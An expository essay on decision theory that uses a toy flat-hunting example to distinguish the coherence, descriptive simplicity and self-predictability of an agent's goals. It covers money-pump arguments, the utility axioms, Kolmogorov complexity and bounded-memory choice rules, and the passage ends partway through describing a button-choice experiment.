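# Coherence, simplicity and self-predictability: three distinct properties of an agent's goals

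## Three questions to ask about an agent's goals

In decision theory and the study of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses between actions to achieve some goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) roughly defines an artificial agent as an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Agency comes in degrees. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes a scale that runs from a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, to a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead, to human beings, who choose their goals, revise them and pursue them for decades.

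Coherence, simplicity and self-predictability are separate properties. An agent's goals are coherent if they do not conflict, and simple if they take few words to state. An agent is self-predictable if it knows its goals well enough to tell you what it will do next. People who reason about very capable agents tend to picture them with all three properties. Must an agent that has one of these properties have the others, or is it at least likely to?

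### A world of 27 flats

To illustrate the terms, we can imagine an agent looking for a flat. Every flat scores 1, 2 or 3 on each of size, quiet and light, and nothing else about it matters. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible flats. We can write them as triples in that order, so 3-1-2 is a large, noisy flat with middling light.

An *outcome* is a way things can turn out, defined narrowly here as the flat in which the agent ends up living. Levine uses a wider definition, attaching value to whole trajectories, meaning the complete sequence of what happens in the world, what the agent observes and what it does. For a flat-hunter, this would include every viewing and every change of mind. But as Katja Grace points out in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), any history of behaviour is consistent under the wide definition, because the agent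 could have goals that rank exactly that history above every other. If only the flat counts, the agent's behaviour can be inconsistent.

A *preference* is a disposition to choose one outcome over another when both are available. We can find out which of two flats the agent prefers by offering it both and seeing which it takes. The 27 flats form 351 pairs, so the agent's preferences amount to 351 answers, some of which may be "either will do". Many economists use the word this way. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. An agent that has never made up its mind between, say, a dark quiet flat and a bright noisy one may have no preference in the philosophers' sense, but it has one in the economists' sense as soon as it has to choose. The economists' sense is more convenient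 here because choices are easier to record than judgements.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The simplest one for flats adds up the three scores. The best flat, 3-3-3, gets 9 and the worst, 1-1-1, gets 3. Seven different flats get 6, including 3-1-2 and 2-2-2, and an agent with this utility function is indifferent between them.

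Preferences over a finite set of sure outcomes have a utility function exactly when they are complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A). Only the order of the utility numbers matters at this stage, so squaring all 27 totals would leave the agent's 351 answers unchanged.

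The word "expected" matters once chance is involved. The expected number of a gamble is the average of its possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a landlord offers a choice between 2-2-2 for certain and a coin toss that gives 3-3-3 on heads and 1-1-1 on tails. For an agent that uses plain totals, the toss is worth (9 + 3)/2 = 6, the same as the certain flat, so it doesn't mind which it gets. For an agent that uses squared totals, the toss is worth (81 + 9)/2 = 45 and the certain flat is worth 36, so it takes the toss. Two agents can therefore rank the flats identically and still choose differently when there is risk.

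In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions under which preferences over gambles have a utility function in this fuller sense. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The other two, as Levine explains them, are continuity, which rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly, and independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change the preference between them. An agent that meets all four conditions behaves *as if* it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function, even if that function isn't represented anywhere inside it. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

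### The goal, the behaviour and the agent

An agent's goal is different from its *policy*, the full rule that takes it from what it has observed to what it does, and the goal can be much shorter. Suppose our agent sees a shortlist of flats and takes one of them. Its policy specifies a choice for each of the 134,217,727 possible shortlists, while the goal behind it may be no longer than "add up the scores". *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) similarly observes that a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, is usually a much more succinct description of a task than the policy. The policy also has to settle whatever the goal leaves open. If several flats on a shortlist tie for the highest total, 6, the policy has to select one of them, perhaps the first on the list.

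Other parts of the agent lie between the goal and the policy. One part is its beliefs about the world. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone with a perfectly friendly goal that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the customer's address. Similarly, a flat-hunter that wants quiet may move in beside a busy railway line because it misread the timetable, which doesn't mean that it likes trains. Another part is the procedure that turns a goal into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner, and they put all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias into it. Some agents also have a *self-model*, the information and beliefs that an agent uses to forecast or explain its own behaviour. The whole agent consists of these parts together with its goal and policy.

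An onlooker sees only an agent's behaviour, which does not determine its goal. An agent that always picks the flat with the highest total may want high totals and choose well, want low totals and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and look up its answers in a table. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. This is easy to prove once you allow planners like these. More surprisingly, they showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't help much. The agent with the reversed goal takes about as many words to describe as the sensible one, and the agent that wants nothing is among the simplest candidates. To narrow down the goal, an observer has to assume something about how well the agent chooses.

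*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether by watching what a system does or by probing its internal states for goals. This is a much stronger claim than Armstrong and Mindermann established, since an assumption about an agent's competence can be reasonable, and people routinely make such assumptions about each other. Still, anyone who claims that a real machine has a simple goal should explain how they know. In the example of the flats, we can avoid this problem by stipulating what the agent wants.

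### Consistency, length and forecast

Suppose, then, that we can put any question we like to the flat-hunter.

Are its choices consistent? An agent's preferences are *coherent* if they contain no cycles, or any other pattern that would lead it to accept a sure loss. An agent that adds up the scores passes this test. An agent that compares two flats feature by feature, and takes whichever wins on more features, can fail it. Offered 3-2-1 and 1-3-2, it takes 1-3-2, which is quieter and lighter. Offered 1-3-2 and 2-1-3, it takes 2-1-3, which is larger and lighter. Offered 2-1-3 and 3-2-1, it goes back to 3-2-1, which is larger and quieter. No utility function fits these three choices, because 3-2-1 would need a higher number than itself. If the agent will also pay a little for each swap, someone can run a money pump on it, a series of trades that leaves it with the flat it started with and less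 money.

Researchers on language models sometimes use "coherence" for something else. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split the resulting error into a part that stays the same from run to run (bias) and a part that varies (variance). Their "error-incoherence" is the variance as a share of the total error. It runs from 0, when the mistakes are all the same, to 1, when they have no pattern. The agent that goes round in a circle does so identically every time, so any errors it makes would score 0. An agent that draws lots among seven equally good flats varies from run to run, even though nothing is wrong with its preferences. In what follows, "coherence" always refers to preferences, not to variation between runs.

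How many bits does it take to state what the agent wants? A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the *simplicity* of a goal is the shortness of its description, measured in bits, in a language chosen beforehand. Utility functions already save space. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *I'm no longer sure that I buy dutch book arguments* (a "Dutch book" is a gambler's term for a set of bets that guarantees a loss) says this was their original purpose, since stating someone's utility function should take much less room than stating all of their preferences. In the flat world, 27 numbers replace 351 comparisons. Sometimes a rule such as "add up the scores" can then replace the 27 numbers. A utility function is *compact* when its description is far shorter than a list of its values. If the agent's 27 numbers had been drawn at random, there would most likely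 be no such rule, and stating what it wants would require listing them all.

Simplicity here refers to the length of the goal, not the complexity of the planner that pursues it. An agent with a simple goal may still need a huge and intricate planner, as a chess engine does to "win the game".

Can the agent say in advance what it will choose? *Self-predictability* is how accurately, and with how little effort, an agent can forecast its own behaviour before it acts. To test this, one could show the agent Monday's shortlist on Sunday, ask which flat it will take, and compare the answer with its actual choice. Repeating the test for a hundred Mondays would give a score for accuracy. The test should also measure the work behind each forecast, since an agent might predict its choice correctly only by going through the entire decision a day early, which saves no work. The forecasts draw on the agent's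 self-model, which may be poor. An agent might sincerely believe that it gives equal weight to size, quiet and light when it actually chooses a sunny room every time. An outsider who has watched it choose might then forecast better than the agent does, but self-predictability measures only the agent's own forecasts.

### Why the three feel like one

A nurse who works nights and sleeps by day wants the quietest flat on the market. The nurse will always take a quieter flat over a noisier one, and won't trade flats in a circle. The aim fits in a single word. If asked before the first viewing which flat they will choose, the nurse can answer immediately and correctly. A friend who has been flat-hunting for a year and can't settle on anything will probably fail all three tests: last week's choices contradict this week's, the list of requirements runs to two pages, and the friend is as surprised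 as anyone by the lease they finally sign. We usually sum up the difference by saying that the nurse knows what they want. Most of us learned what a goal is from people like these, in whom the three tests usually agree, so we seldom have reason to apply them separately.

Some of the mathematics can lead to the same habit. Levine describes a tradition from theoretical neuroscience in which an agent's goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive. An animal built this way might assign almost all the probability to being at 37°C. A chill is then an improbable observation, so the animal acts to get warm again. Levine writes that "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true." Wanting is very close to forecasting here, but the agent's goal is still separate from its actual expectations. If those expectations replaced the goal, the way to avoid surprise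 would be to sit in a dark, quiet room. The prediction Levine describes is also about what the agent will observe, whereas self-predictability concerns what it will do.

### Two arguments that need the answers to agree

A well-known argument infers from the coherence of capable agents that their goals will be simple. The critical essay *There are no coherence theorems* describes the argument as usually starting from the claim that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is liable to pass up options that are better by its own standards. Sufficiently advanced agents won't do this, the argument continues, so their choices will fit a utility function. It then concludes that this function will be compact, or, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion puts it, that highly capable agents "will tend to have behavior explainable via simple utility functions."

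The other argument starts from a claim by the philosopher Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, that a drive to understand oneself is what turns mere behaviour into action. For example, a person who is sobbing and realizes that grief is the cause can go on to have a good cry because crying now makes sense to them. According to the argument, an agent with such a drive would find a few consistent goals easier to understand than many conflicting ones, and would come to favour them.

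## What money-pump arguments show about consistency

The agent that takes whichever flat wins on more features has circular preferences. If flat A scores 3-2-1, flat B 2-1-3 and flat C 1-3-2, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Suppose the agent lives in A and will pay one unit of money to move to any flat it prefers. A dealer offers it C, so it pays one unit and moves. It then pays another unit to move to B, which beats C, and a third to move back to A, which beats B. The agent is now three units poorer and in the flat where it started. Its preferences haven't changed, so the dealer can start again.

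The agent could avoid the money pump by never paying for anything. Gustafsson (2022) rules this out in *Money-Pump Arguments* by assuming that anyone who prefers one option to another would give up at least some tiny amount to get it. That seems fair, since someone who wouldn't give up even a penny for an option hardly prefers it. An agent that adds up the scores avoids the pump without refusing all payments, because A, B and C all total 6 and it won't pay anything to move between them.

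The feature-counting rule produces only two circles among the 27 flats, this one and another that runs through 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. The other 21 flats belong to neither, so an agent could use the rule for years without noticing anything wrong with it.

### People who choose in circles

Some people choose this way too. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes an experiment in which Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners. One was very intelligent, plain and well off. Another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Scored from 1 to 3 on intelligence, looks and wealth, the candidates are 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3, the same scores as the other circle in the flat world.

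Seventeen of the 62 students had circular preferences, all in the direction that the feature-counting rule predicts. If the circles had come from careless answers, some would probably have gone the other way. The other 45 students ranked the candidates without a circle, 21 of them from most to least intelligent. The experiment was informal and the marriage choices were hypothetical, so 17 in 62 is a poor guide to how common circular preferences are. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, nevertheless drew the bold conclusion from such evidence that in many economic situations, no utility function describes people's preferences even approximately.

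Requiring a bigger majority doesn't prevent circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that twelve options can form a circle in which each beats the next on eleven features out of twelve. Most of us would be very tempted to call an option better if it won by that margin, so a rule that seems sensible can lead to circles, and an agent needs some reason to give up the rule.

### The axioms and the theorem

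The usual reason appeals to the four conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern identified. Write X ≽ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y", and pX + (1 − p)Z for a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The conditions, or axioms, apply to all gambles X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≽ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, whatever p is.
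- Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then for some p the agent is indifferent between Y and pX + (1 − p)Z.

By the theorem, preferences have a utility function, u, if and only if they satisfy all four axioms. Continuity also provides a way to measure u. The scale can run from 0 for the worst flat to 1 for the best. If the agent is indifferent between 2-2-2 for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best flat and a 1/4 chance of the worst, then u(2-2-2) is 3/4.

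The feature-counting agent breaks transitivity. People often break another condition, independence, and the best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred lottery tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. But they would also rather have $2,500 on 33 tickets than $2,400 on 34, with nothing on the rest. The two decisions differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 in the first decision and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. Under independence, those tickets shouldn't affect which option the person prefers. No utility function over the prizes fits both choices, but many people who make them see nothing to correct.

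The theorem connects the axioms with a utility function, but someone who doesn't care about the axioms can accept it without changing any preferences. Money-pump arguments are meant to show why an agent should care. Gustafsson looks for a money pump against violations of each axiom. He finds ones he considers compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something that is almost a money pump for continuity.

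### Pumps against an agent that looks ahead

The dealer's scheme works on an agent that treats each offer as if it were the last. An agent that knows the whole scheme can instead work backwards from the end, a method called backward induction. If it reached the last offer, it would be in B, two units down, and would pay another to get A. Accepting the middle offer therefore means ending up in A three units down, while refusing it means staying in C one unit down. The agent prefers C to A, so it would refuse. This means accepting the opening offer gets it C for one unit, which is worth it to the agent, so it makes that one trade and stops.

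Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) showed that foresight doesn't protect an agent with circular preferences from a persistent dealer, though many philosophers had concluded that it does. The dealer makes offers over three rounds, repeating any offer the agent refuses. In the final round the agent will accept, because it prefers the new flat and knows that no more offers will follow. Refusing earlier only means making one trade fewer in total, and the agent always prefers the flat it would reach with one more trade. For example, it would rather finish in A after three trades than in B after two. So it accepts every offer and, as it foresaw, ends up back in A, three units poorer.

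A well-known weakness of backward induction is that the agent has to predict what it would do after refusing an offer it should have accepted. After such a mistake, it might reasonably doubt that it would choose well next time, and then the chain of predictions breaks. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem with a different series of offers. The agent again starts in A. The dealer first offers to leave in exchange for one unit. If the agent refuses, the dealer offers a free swap to B, and if the agent refuses that as well, a free swap to C. Accepting any offer ends the dealing.

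At the last offer, the agent would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. At the start, then, it must choose between paying one unit to stay in A and ending up in B. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays to stay in a flat it could have kept for nothing.

This version needs less trust because the agent never has to trust itself after a mistake. Suppose that refusing to pay were rational. The agent would then have no reason to doubt itself when the dealer offered B. If refusing B were rational too, the agent would expect to choose rationally at the last offer and take C. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B can't be rational, and it would take B. Refusing to pay would therefore lead to B, which the agent likes less than A minus one unit, so refusing to pay can't be rational either. If the agent will always pay one more cent for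 the next step in the cycle, the same reasoning commits it to an opening payment of more than a million dollars, given a long enough series of offers.

Both schemes depend on the agent correctly predicting its own choices. Rabinowicz describes backward induction as "self-predictive reasoning". Suppose the agent wrongly believes it would never leave A for C. It expects to stay in A for free if it refuses every offer, so it won't pay the dealer to go away. It also refuses B, which it likes less than A. The dealer then offers C, and the agent accepts, contrary to its prediction. Because of its false belief, the agent has avoided the pump and moved to a flat it prefers to A without paying anything.

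As Gustafsson explains, losing money to a dealer counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knew in advance what the dealer was going to do. People with perfectly good preferences also lose money to those who know more than they do, so a shortsighted agent's loss to the first dealer does not show that its preferences are at fault. The argument that a rational agent must be coherent therefore assumes an agent that can already predict itself, at least in this small way, so it cannot also show that coherence makes an agent self-predictable.

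### Whether the loss proves anything

Rabinowicz accepts that a dealer can exploit circular preferences, but he doubts that this makes them irrational. His example is a married couple who share their property. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. A dealer can charge the wife to move from A to B, the husband to move from B to C, and the wife again to move back to A. The couple have lost money, but neither of them has circular preferences or has acted foolishly. Rabinowicz thinks a single agent making decisions at different times can be in a similar position. It would do better if its earlier and later selves cooperated, but each decision can be rational even if they don't.

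The philosopher Edward McClennen calls an agent resolute if it looks over all the outcomes it could reach, picks a plan that leads to a good one and sticks to it. A resolute flat-hunter could plan to take C for one unit and turn down whatever came next. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he holds that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, so an old plan is no reason to turn down a flat that it now prefers. Even if he is right about rationality, the designers of a machine needn't follow his principle and can build an agent that keeps to its plans if that saves money.

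### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that an agent can avoid sure losses without having complete preferences, and so without having a utility function. Suppose an agent sometimes chooses a quiet, dark flat over a noisy, bright one and sometimes does the reverse. If it is indifferent between them, a month's free rent on the quiet flat will make it choose that flat every time. If it still sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, it has a *preferential gap*. No utility function allows this, because the quiet flat would need the same utility as the bright one both with and without the free month, even though the agent prefers it with the free month.

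Gustafsson discusses a pump for such an agent. It starts in the quiet flat, swaps it for the bright one, and then swaps the bright flat for the quiet one minus one unit. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it ends up back in the quiet flat, one unit poorer. However, nothing obliges it to make either swap. Gustafsson acknowledges that the agent might stop at the bright flat, in which case the dealer would gain nothing. He replies that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be irrational too.

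Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never taking anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the quiet flat, it won't take the same flat at a higher price. If the agent looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it act against a preference. That could happen only if every remaining option were worse than something it had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would have avoided that position. But the policy can make an agent with circular preferences act against one of them. After leaving A for C, the feature-counting agent would have to refuse B, even though it prefers B to C.

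Gustafsson's principle about what the agent can still reach would rule out this policy, since the agent is taking account of a flat that it can no longer have. But again, a machine can remember past options and take them into account. Another reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can miss gains. Suppose the agent in the quiet flat could swap it for the bright one, and then swap that for the quiet flat with a free month's rent. It might not make the first swap, and so miss the free month. Critics infer that the agent would benefit from filling in its gaps. It does have some reason to, but it could also plan to make both swaps, which wouldn't go against any of its preferences.

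One respondent to Thornley offered a short proof that if nobody can money-pump an agent, it has no circular preferences. The proof assumes completeness, because it begins with an agent that has a price for switching between any two options. Thornley accepts the proof but denies that a utility function follows from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists take an intermediate position, that a rational agent may have gaps in its preferences as long as it could fill them without violating transitivity or any other requirement. The case against circular preferences is therefore stronger than the case for a utility function.

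### Behaviour and what lies behind it

Even the argument against circular preferences assumes that only the flat counts as an outcome. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that an agent could value whole histories instead. If the flat-hunter assigns 1 to the history in which it pays three units to return to A, and 0 to every other history, then it does as well as possible by paying. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the idea with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted the trip, so they haven't been money-pumped. On Shah's construction, even a creature that lies on the ground twitching can count as coherent, since it might want exactly those twitches. If coherence is compatible with every behaviour, we can't infer from it that advanced AI will pursue goals in any recognizable sense.

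One response, from Gustafsson, is to treat two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. He argues that "A minus one unit" and "A minus one unit when I could have kept A for free" don't differ in that way. This rescues the money-pump argument, but only by adding to the four axioms a view about what agents may reasonably want.

Grace instead replies that an agent has actual preferences, which may conflict even if an observer can make up a goal that fits its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts $1 off for going only in the evenings. The program probably wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently each time, rather than wanting that exact sequence of purchases. If so, it has a reason to change, and changing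 would alter what it does. Its makers, or competitors that waste less, can also put pressure on it to change. Grace concludes that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself under this pressure only if it notices the conflict, stands to lose enough to bother about it, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. The feature-counting agent may never meet a dealer who knows about its two circles. Gustafsson would still call its preferences irrational, because he holds that preferences are irrational if they would lead to trouble in even one possible situation. But the chance of meeting such a dealer matters a great deal for predicting what real machines will be like. Grace herself observes that hundreds of thousands of years haven't been enough to make humans coherent.

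### Circles without a dealer

Cyclic preferences may cause an agent trouble even without a dealer. A participant in an online discussion of these arguments suggested thinking of preferences as steps in deliberation. The flat-hunter looks at its shortlist and provisionally settles on A. It then notices C, which it prefers to A, then B, which it prefers to C, and then A again, which it prefers to B. It keeps going round this circle and wastes time thinking. The suggested fix is to treat A, B and C as equal and move on, because 3-2-3, which beats all three, may be further down the list.

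Bar-Hillel and Margalit had noticed the same problem and considered another remedy, which is to strike out each flat as soon as it loses a comparison. The search then always ends, but whoever writes the list can choose the flat by changing the order. If the agent compares A with C first, C wins and then loses to B. If it compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C.

This gives even a solitary agent a reason to get rid of its circular preferences, but it can do so in many ways. Any of the 13 possible rankings of A, B and C, counting ties, would remove the circle. The agent could rank the three flats equally, as the agent that adds up scores does, or go by size alone, much as 21 of May's students went by intelligence. Its new preferences don't have to be simple either. Grace mentions a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on every other day. Those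 preferences don't conflict, so coherence gives the creature no reason to drop the Tuesday exception.

There are about 10²⁸ ways to rank all 27 flats without ties. One ranking goes by size, then quiet, then light. Another follows the order of 27 shuffled cards, one for each flat. If we give the flats numbers that match either ranking, an agent that judges gambles by their expected number will satisfy all four axioms, and a dealer can't money-pump it. Coherence limits how an agent's preferences fit together, but not how long they take to write down.

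## How long a description a goal needs

We can measure the length of a goal by writing it as a computer program. A program for the shuffled ranking would have to contain the order of the 27 cards, while one for the ranking by size, then quiet, then light could work out the order from a short rule. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea separately in the 1960s while working on induction, information and randomness, respectively.

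The length of the description a goal needs depends on the programming language. Suppose a goal takes 40 bits in Python. We could write a Python interpreter in LISP and give it the same 40 bits, so the goal's length in LISP is at most 40 bits plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every goal. We could also write a LISP interpreter in Python, so the two lengths never differ by more than a fixed constant, however long the goal is. This result is the *invariance theorem*, and it is why people often speak of "the" complexity of an object without naming a language.

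The constant matters a lot for short goals. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would disagree by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". A few hundred bits are negligible for his example, the text of *War and Peace*, but the flat-hunter's goals are themselves a few hundred bits long at most. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, which makes estimates for short strings unstable.

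Any language can easily be rigged to give the shuffled ranking a short description. In the new language, the program "0" prints the shuffled ranking, and a 1 followed by any program from the old language runs that program. The shuffled ranking now takes one bit, and every other goal takes one bit more than it did in the old language.

A more natural example is an agent that knows the flats only by randomly assigned serial numbers. It has no words for size, quiet or light, so it needs a table of each flat's scores before it can state the goal "largest first". An agent's *ontology* is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world and state its goals, and people disagree about which ontology to use when judging whether a goal is compact. The counts below assume a language with words for the three features.

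There is also no general way to compute Kolmogorov complexity. If a program could do it for any string, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a billion bits. But this short program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, researchers usually run compression software, which gives only an upper limit on the complexity. A short description proves that a goal is simple, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the goal is complex.

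### Counting the flat-hunter's goals

The baseline for measuring how much coherence shortens a goal's description is an agent that always picks one flat from a pair, never answering "either will do", but follows no rule from one pair to the next. Each of its 351 answers takes one bit, so stating its preferences takes 351 bits.

If the agent is coherent, its answers all follow from a ranking of the 27 flats. There are 27! possible rankings (27 × 26 × 25 and so on down to 1), so specifying one takes log₂(27!), or about 93 bits. That is about 258 bits fewer than the 351 needed without coherence. Coherence is a demanding condition, since someone who tossed a coin for each pair would have less than one chance in 10⁷⁷ of producing a ranking. If we let the agent be indifferent between flats, the description takes about 556 bits without coherence and 107 with it.

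Now suppose the agent goes feature by feature in a fixed order, and looks at the next feature only when two flats tie on the previous ones. It can put three features in 6 orders, and it can want either more or less of each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. That makes 48 rankings, and picking one out takes log₂(48), or about 5.6 bits. (None of these figures includes the cost of explaining the code, such as the instruction "go feature by feature".)

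So a coherent goal can take 6 bits to describe, or 93. A different language can give short descriptions to different rankings, but no language can give them to most of the 27! rankings, because there are too few short strings. There are 2 strings of one bit, 4 of two bits, 8 of three bits and so on. Including the empty string, that makes 2ᵐ − 1 strings shorter than m bits. Each string describes at most one goal, so fewer than 2ᵐ goals have descriptions shorter than m bits. Fewer than one ranking in a thousand therefore has a description shorter than 83 bits, and fewer than one in 77 trillion has a description shorter than 47 bits, about half the usual length.

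A goal takes still longer to describe if the agent faces gambles, because the agent then needs utilities as well as a ranking. We can set the utility of the best flat to 1 and the worst to 0, but each of the other 25 flats can have any utility in between. Stating each of those 25 utilities to the nearest thousandth takes about 10 bits, and identifying the best and worst flats takes about 9 more, so the whole utility function takes roughly 260 bits. More decimal places would take more bits, with no upper limit.

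The gap in description length between simple goals and typical ones grows quickly as the world gets bigger. With ten features instead of three, there are 59,049 possible flats. An arbitrary ranking of them takes about 850,000 bits, while a ranking that goes feature by feature takes about 32. A difference of a few hundred bits between programming languages no longer matters much. But the bigger world doesn't help an agent that knows the flats only by serial number, because the table of scores it lacks has also grown to about 850,000 bits.

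We can't predict real agents' goals from the counting argument, because those goals aren't chosen at random. Designers like goals they can write down, and a learning process may favour some goals over others. But since almost all coherent goals need long descriptions, any tendency towards goals with short descriptions must come from something other than coherence.

### The goal, the policy and the whole agent

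If the flat-hunter's policy followed no rule at all, stating its choice from every possible shortlist would take about 500 million bits, roughly the size of a small music collection. A coherent agent's policy looks just as bulky when we write it out as a table, but it has a much shorter description: the ranking, followed by "take the highest-ranked flat on the list". This is an instance of a general inequality in the short guide *Algorithmic Information Theory*. If a program f computes an output f(x) from x, then, up to a constant,

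K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f),

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity. With x as the goal and f as the planner that turns the goal into choices, the policy is at most about as long as the two together.

If an agent always chooses its favourite and its ranking has no ties, the inequality also holds in the other direction. We can recover the ranking from the policy by looking up which flat the agent chooses from each shortlist of two. The shortest descriptions of its goal and its policy therefore differ in length by at most a constant.

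The descriptions of the goal and the policy differ in length when the agent chooses badly. An agent that always takes the first flat on the list has a very short policy, even if it has a 93-bit ranking that it never uses. An agent that wants only quiet has a very short goal, but if it makes thousands of slips with no pattern, its policy must include every slip. A goal built in Shah's way, with a 1 for one exact history and a 0 for all the others, takes about as many bits to describe as the history itself.

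A description of the whole agent also includes its beliefs, which may take much longer to describe than everything else. The pizza-delivery drone, for example, needs a map of the whole city even if its goal is simple.

Even separating a person's goal from their planner takes a lot of information. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any reasonable split of human behaviour into what we want and how we err is complex, more so than it intuitively seems. The split has to include our judgements about which choices are mistakes, and those judgements are complicated. For example, someone who puts off looking for a new flat may be lazy or may like their current one. Their argument is about humans, and a machine's behaviour could be easier to split.

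### Choosing with a small memory

*Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) uses a different measure of simplicity, based on how much a chooser has to remember. It introduces the measure with an example from airline booking. In 1981, American Airlines, which ran the reservation system that travel agents were using, found that agents booked the first flight on their screen 53 percent of the time and a flight from somewhere on the first screen almost 92 percent of the time. Smaller airlines alleged that American was manipulating the order of the flights, and the US government eventually regulated the display.

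In his model, an agent reads a list of options one at a time and remembers only which of several *states* it is in. After reading an option, it either stops and chooses or moves to some state and reads on. The complexity of a choice rule is the smallest number of states an agent needs to carry it out.

Taking the top-ranked flat from any list requires 26 states. The agent has to remember the best flat it has seen so far, which could be any of the 27 except its favourite, since it can stop as soon as it finds that one. Taking the first flat that is good enough, or the last flat on the list if none is, is what economists call *satisficing*. It requires only one state, because the agent never has to remember a flat it has passed over.

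Salant proved that any rule with fewer states than utility maximization has a framing effect, meaning that how the options are presented can change the choice. For at least one pair of options, the agent will take whichever comes first, or whichever comes last. He also proved that among rules that ignore order, those that rank the options and take the best need the fewest states.

This is a real link between simplicity and coherence. The feature-counting agent, for instance, saves no memory by having circular preferences. If it breaks ties by size and then by quiet, it picks the same option from any pair in either order, so it needs at least 26 states, as many as an agent without circular preferences. But the link doesn't depend on how long the goal's description is. The shuffled ranking takes 26 states, and so does the ranking by size, then quiet, then light, which is shorter to describe.

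Suppose an agent has fewer than 26 states. Salant worked out which rule gives it the highest expected utility with the states it has, assuming the options on the list arrive at random. The best rule is a kind of satisficing in which the agent's standards depend on what it has already seen. For example, an agent with two states that is looking for a flat starts with a certain threshold and takes any flat above it. If it comes across one particular flat, it remembers that flat as a fallback and raises its threshold. If it reaches the end of the list, it takes the better of the fallback and the last flat.

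Moving a flat towards the front of the list makes this agent more likely to choose it, unless the flat was last. Moving a rejected flat to the end can also get it chosen. Adding a flat to the list can leave the agent worse off, because it may settle for the new flat and never reach a better one. Yet no other rule with two states does better on average, so an agent that uses little memory may have good reason to give up some consistency.

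Salant counts only states, and he acknowledges that other factors matter too, such as the effort of finding the next option. But there is evidence that skilled people satisfice. Salant and Spenkuch (2025) tested a satisficing model, in which complicated moves are harder to evaluate correctly, on hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players. They found that the data fit the model's predictions, and they rejected maximization.

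### Paying to remember less

*Complexity and Procedural Choice* (Banovetz and Oprea, 2022) tested directly whether people give up money to use fewer states. Subjects played a game with two buttons. Whichever button a subject tried first paid 65 points every time. The other also paid a fixed amount, equally likely to be 0, 65 or 100 points, which the subject could discover only by trying it. After each choice, the game had a one-in-ten chance of ending. The best strategy is to try the other button immediately, go back if it pays 0 and stay if it pays 100.

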